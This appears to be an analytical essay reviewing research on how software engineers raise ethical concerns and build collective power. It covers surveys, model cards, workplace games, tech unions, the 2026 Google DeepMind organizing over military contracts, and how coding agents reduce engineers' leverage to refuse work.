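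Many respondents blamed the job market. One would have been “so grateful to have any type of computing science job at all,” and another said that listings had fallen by 35%. Widder's 2022 advice that engineers with unmet concerns could easily find work elsewhere would have been little use to them, because a student with no offers can't threaten to go to another employer.

But the job market is probably only part of the explanation. Canadians more often wrote about needing any job, while Americans more often wrote about pay and career progression. One American said their application was “contingent on how much they are willing to buy my morals from me.” Yet final-year students and graduates in the two countries gave ethics almost the same average rank, 5.07 in Canada and 5.14 in the United States. Abdalla and colleagues note that many students choose computer science for the money, so pay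 might have come first in a better market too. Testing that would require repeating the survey as the market changes.

Respondents also underestimated how much their peers cared. Among the final-year students and graduates, 30% said military use of their work was a concern or a strong concern, but only 17% thought most job seekers in their field felt that way. If working engineers make the same mistake, some who feel alone with a concern may have colleagues who share it.

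The sample is small, and Abdalla and colleagues do not treat it as representative. They recruited through university departments, professors and university forums on Reddit. They told participants the survey was about job-search preferences, which should have made it less likely to attract only people interested in ethics. A low ranking for ethics also doesn't rule out ethical refusals, since someone could put pay first and ethics last when comparing ordinary jobs and still refuse to work on weapons.

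## Widder's case for treating AI ethics as a question of labor and power

Widder and colleagues concluded that technology ethics puts too much effort into helping engineers spot problems and too little into helping them get problems fixed. Their argument has four steps:

1. Engineers already notice ethical problems in the software they work on.
2. A tool that helps them notice more problems reduces harm only if someone can then pay for a fix or stop the product.
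3. Engineers acting alone often can't do either.
4. Researchers, teachers and toolmakers should therefore help engineers build power, especially collective power, which comes from acting together through unions, joint letters, strikes or coordinated refusal.

### From noticing a problem to fixing it

The survey respondents described their concerns without a checklist, so engineers can notice some problems unaided. But because the researchers were looking for people who had noticed something, their study can't show how many problems engineers miss, and tools for noticing problems may still be worth having. Widder and colleagues argue that these tools aren't enough when the person with the concern can't change the design or the budget.

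Widder and colleagues also warn that such tools can do harm. A company can use them to focus criticism on a system's design rather than the company's business, or cite its voluntary efforts as a reason not to regulate it. Training can also suggest that engineers' lack of moral imagination is the main cause of harm. Widder and colleagues cite Fiesler, Garrett and Beard (2020), who reviewed 115 university courses on technology ethics and found that fewer than a quarter touched on subjects such as capitalism, financial models and pricing. Widder and colleagues wanted courses to teach students how to argue for a fix in terms an employer cares about, how to plan a career around their values, and how technology workers organize.

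The last step of the argument is the weakest because, even if engineers can't get problems fixed on their own, collective action is not the only alternative. Legislators could ban a product, or a company could authorize an internal reviewer to stop a launch, and the study did not compare these options. The case for labor rests on employers' need for engineers, or as the insurance consultant put it, “This work doesn't get done without us.”

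Widder and colleagues also argue that research on technology ethics should extend beyond AI and the largest companies. They point out that using AI is a design choice and that many of the concerns in their survey don't depend on it. For example, an app can track workers after hours with or without machine learning. They dispute a 2020 paper by Haydn Belfield that described the AI community as organized and acting together, because none of their interviewees who worked on AI saw themselves that way.

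A movement that included contractors and programmers at banks or construction companies would have many more potential members, but it would be harder to organize because people scattered across small firms have no common employer to bargain with. The best-known collective protests have come from the companies that Widder and colleagues want researchers to look beyond.

### Applying the argument to a model card

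The argument suggests several questions to ask about any ethics intervention. Here they are applied to a model card, the short record that a developer publishes with an AI model.

| Question | Answer for a model card |
|---|---|
| Does it help engineers notice problems they would otherwise miss? | Often. Results broken down by group can expose errors that an overall score hides. |
| Does it cover a product's purpose and customers as well as its design? | Partly. The developer lists intended uses, but nobody has to justify building the model. |
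| Does it give anyone the authority or money to fix a problem or stop a release? | No. A company can publish poor results and release the model anyway. |
| Does it protect someone who objects? | No. An engineer who records a harm is as easy to fire as before. |
| Does it help people with the same concern find one another? | Not by design. One person can fill in the card alone. |

An engineer who finds that a smile detector makes more mistakes with older men can record this on the model card, but still needs a manager to pay for better training data. People outside the company may have more influence, since a customer could read the card and refuse to buy the model, or a regulator could require certain results before a release. In those cases the card is useful because the customer or regulator already has the power to act on it.

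### Numbers and lived experience

In *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024), Widder drew on 75 interviews with technologists between early 2021 and late 2023 to examine why some ethical claims are taken more seriously than others. Many interviewees saw ethics paperwork, including model cards, as a chore. One machine learning engineer, the only woman on her team, worked out the steps for releasing one product and then had to do them for every later product.

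Another engineer disliked model cards because two people might fill in the same card differently. His team was building software to calculate the answers, and he hadn't decided whether the task needed a person. Widder values such disagreement because people in different positions may know about different harms. He argues that ethics work gains authority when it looks automatic and quantitative, and that companies may then find it easier to dismiss what people know from experience.

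His main example is the virtual reality developer who had asked for more skin colors and one-handed controls. She was the only woman of color on the team. She first cited research on why diversity helps and how it brings users back to a product. When that didn't work, she told the team that she had put on the device and seen white hands in place of her own. She worried that colleagues would attribute her view to her identity, so she tried not to "rock the boat too much." The team still turned her down and made the hands gray, a "colorblind" solution she disliked.

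The case is better evidence about power than about numbers. If her company had simply preferred formal evidence to personal experience, the research papers should have helped her, but they didn't help either. She had no paying customer behind her and no authority to approve the work herself. This is the same case reported in the 2023 paper, so it adds detail to that study but is not an independent example.

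Widder still sees value in measurement. He describes Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's tests of facial recognition, which found disparities by gender and skin type, as crucial and powerful. He proposes "humble technical practices," in which developers make clear what their measurements leave out. For instance, a developer could add to a facial recognition model card that the error rates don't measure whether people want cameras to identify them at all.

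### Who is in the room

People also hold back because of who is listening. In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) studied what gives people a "license to critique," the freedom to raise concerns that a company's standards don't already list. The phrase comes from earlier research on corporate sustainability standards. Many teams did not want outsiders at their real ethics discussions, so the researchers asked 16 people in four existing teams to play a card game called *What Could Go Wrong?* Three teams worked at two multinational companies, and the fourth was a group of activists concerned about policing and prison technology in their city.

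In each round, players match a technology, such as autonomous food delivery, with a person or event, such as a blind user, a random crash or locusts, and discuss what might happen. Each team played for 90 minutes. The researchers then individually interviewed all but one player about how the game compared with their usual discussions.

Participants said that some concerns were considered out of scope at work. One described trying to raise the climate impact of large language models with colleagues, who answered that they had been told to use them. Another had been told she was too negative and was saving her disagreements for the issues she felt most strongly about. Participants were also careful about what they said in front of managers. Speaking openly was easier in the game because nobody's own project was at stake, and one player told his teammates for the first time that a robot he had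 worked on had killed its operator.

That freedom may not last when discussion turns to a real product. A participant who had seen similar training exercises said people became defensive as soon as their own projects came up. Widder and colleagues concluded that games are unlikely to change products directly but may help people find colleagues who share their concerns. One player said the game helped her see "who my allies are in this fight." The researchers did not follow the teams afterwards, so it is unknown whether any of these allies later acted together.

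Madaio and colleagues found that some practitioners feared for their careers if they pushed for fairness, and that a checklist could help them by making fairness a legitimate subject to raise. If the virtual reality team had had an official checklist that included accessibility, the developer could have asked her colleagues to follow their own rules without having to defend her identity. She would still have needed someone to approve the work, but asking would have been less risky.

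Widder accepts that checklists can empower individuals, but objects that they do so only for the concerns on the list. A list can be broad, and the one by Madaio and colleagues includes the question of whether a system should exist at all. But a company that depends on military contracts has little reason to adopt an item about refusing them.

### From individual objections to collective action

Widder and colleagues report in one part of the 2023 study that one interviewee mentioned unions, and in another that two participants did, without explaining the difference. The interviewee they quote had tried some union organizing but was “doing that alone.” Their recommendation to build collective power therefore rests mainly on the failures of individuals and on other research about organizing at large firms, and the study includes almost no collective action by which to judge it.

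Acting with a few colleagues may not be enough. In *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work*, Wong (2025) describes a user experience worker, Francine, whose company sold software to an organization involved in harming migrant families. When this client asked for help with the software, she and a coworker drafted a letter of objection. Her immediate manager was supportive, but a senior executive's reply amounted to "do your job." The company then hired an outside contractor to help the client.

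Larger groups have won more, though mostly on other issues. For *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025), Sum, Konvicka and colleagues interviewed 44 people who had organized technology workers at 28 workplaces in the United States. They included engineers, customer support staff, warehouse workers and union employees. Many wanted to organize against military, policing or environmental harms, but most campaigns put pay and job security first. The paper lists gains such as higher salaries, better healthcare, more time off and protection from intrusive monitoring, but no canceled products or contracts.

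Employers had several ways to break up a campaign. One shut down its internal messaging system for weeks during mass layoffs, and organizers couldn't tell who still worked there. Another offered every employee money to leave, and so many accepted that the union dissolved. A startup lost its funding after its union campaign became public, and managers told staff that voting for the union would probably kill the company. Workers on H-1B visas had to be careful about supporting a union openly.

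Collective action depends on some of the same things that individual objections do, such as savings and secure immigration status. Sum and colleagues' interviews can't show how often campaigns succeed, because the researchers recruited people who were already organizers, and three of the four had been heavily involved in union campaigns themselves.

### Google and DeepMind in 2026

Google is a better test of whether workers can use collective power over a company's purpose, because some of its staff have organized around military contracts. Employees protested in a joint letter in April 2026. On May 1 the US Department of War named Google among eight companies with agreements on using AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

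Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, had also tried to stop the deal from inside. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he recounts taking his case to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and proposing a framework that the company never evaluated. He writes that senior managers insisted Google wouldn't give in, and that the company then quietly signed.

DeepMind staff in London decided in May to seek a union. British law has since made organizing somewhat easier. Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters after a change in the law*, reported in November that Google would let the union Prospect recruit at its offices, because unions had gained a legal right to enter workplaces.

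As of December 1, the staff had not yet voted. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the union would represent about 1,200 people if it won. Organizers want a contract that lets employees refuse certain projects on ethical grounds, such as technology for indiscriminate killing or surveillance. Management says staff can negotiate over matters such as holiday pay and hours, but not over which contracts they work on. British law partly supports management. A union that wins recognition through the official procedure can generally insist on bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, but needs the employer's agreement to bargain over anything else. Winning the vote would therefore not by itself give staff a right to refuse military work.

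*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported in October that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had been part of the union effort, had left over DeepMind's current military contracts. She also made public an employment agreement that barred researchers for life from criticizing DeepMind, and Steinhorn reports that the company is now looking to amend such agreements. Amending them would make it easier for others to speak out but would leave the military contracts in place. Steinhorn is sympathetic to the union, and her account relies on Liguori and two anonymous supporters.

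More familiar demands can draw many supporters at Google. In July, union leaders delivered a petition with 4,500 signatures asking for protection from layoffs, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). This fits Sum and colleagues' finding that most campaigns start with job security and pay.

Others have called on staff to leave. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, a call to withhold labor from the firms that build the most advanced models. Employers may be able to replace people who leave one at a time, as often happened in the 2023 study. A large group leaving together would be harder to replace, but its departure would leave the companies with fewer employees who might object to a dangerous project. The DeepMind organizers instead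 want people to keep their jobs and refuse particular work.

### Whose values engineers would serve

Giving engineers more power might not benefit the public. Most respondents to the 2022 survey were men, and most lived in North America or Europe, while the software they worked on could affect anyone. Widder and colleagues cite Jakesch and colleagues (2022), who found that AI practitioners have different values from the general public in designing AI systems.

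Engineers could also use their power in ways that Widder would oppose. Most of the final-year students and graduates whom Abdalla and colleagues surveyed did not call military use of their work a concern, and a union with such members might vote to keep a profitable defense contract. The executive in Francine's case had a related worry, that if she could turn down this client, anyone could stop work because of their personal values.

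But the public doesn't gain a say when engineers stay silent, because managers, clients and investors then make the decision, and they aren't representative either. A right to refuse is also narrower than a right to decide. Engineers who won't work on weapons can't choose what their company builds instead, and a government can look for another supplier. If enough of them refuse, though, they could veto something that most people want.

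Giving other groups power would better answer this objection. One organizer whom Sum and colleagues interviewed had met members of a nurses' union that had secured algorithmic transparency in their contract. Other organizers wanted closer ties between engineers, warehouse workers and local immigrant groups. People who have to live or work with a system would then have some influence of their own, without having to rely on its developers to share their concerns.

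### Coding agents and the power to withhold labor

AI coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, have weakened the claim that the work doesn't get done without engineers. The contractor on the debt model believed his colleagues could not have deployed it without him, but with a coding agent they might have. An engineer's refusal is much less of a problem for an employer when a manager can give the task to software.

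Workers can also lose their jobs to systems they helped build. One data analyst told Sum and colleagues about labeling data for AI meant to automate that same work. The analyst later learned that hundreds of collaborators in India had been laid off because the AI had been trained enough.

Some workers still have strong bargaining power. Liguori told Steinhorn that systems such as Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT need continuous maintenance, which makes their makers vulnerable to strikes. DeepMind's researchers are also hard to replace, and the company has had no layoffs in years. But these workers are a small number of people at a few laboratories, and the contractors and employees of ordinary firms who made up most of Widder's interviewees have much less power. Even the DeepMind organizers want to unionize soon, before companies claim that automation can replace researchers too.

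Automation could also leave fewer people who know what a product is for. If a coding agent had prepared the videos of garment workers for the "object tracking" project, perhaps nobody on the team would have known there was a reason to refuse the work.
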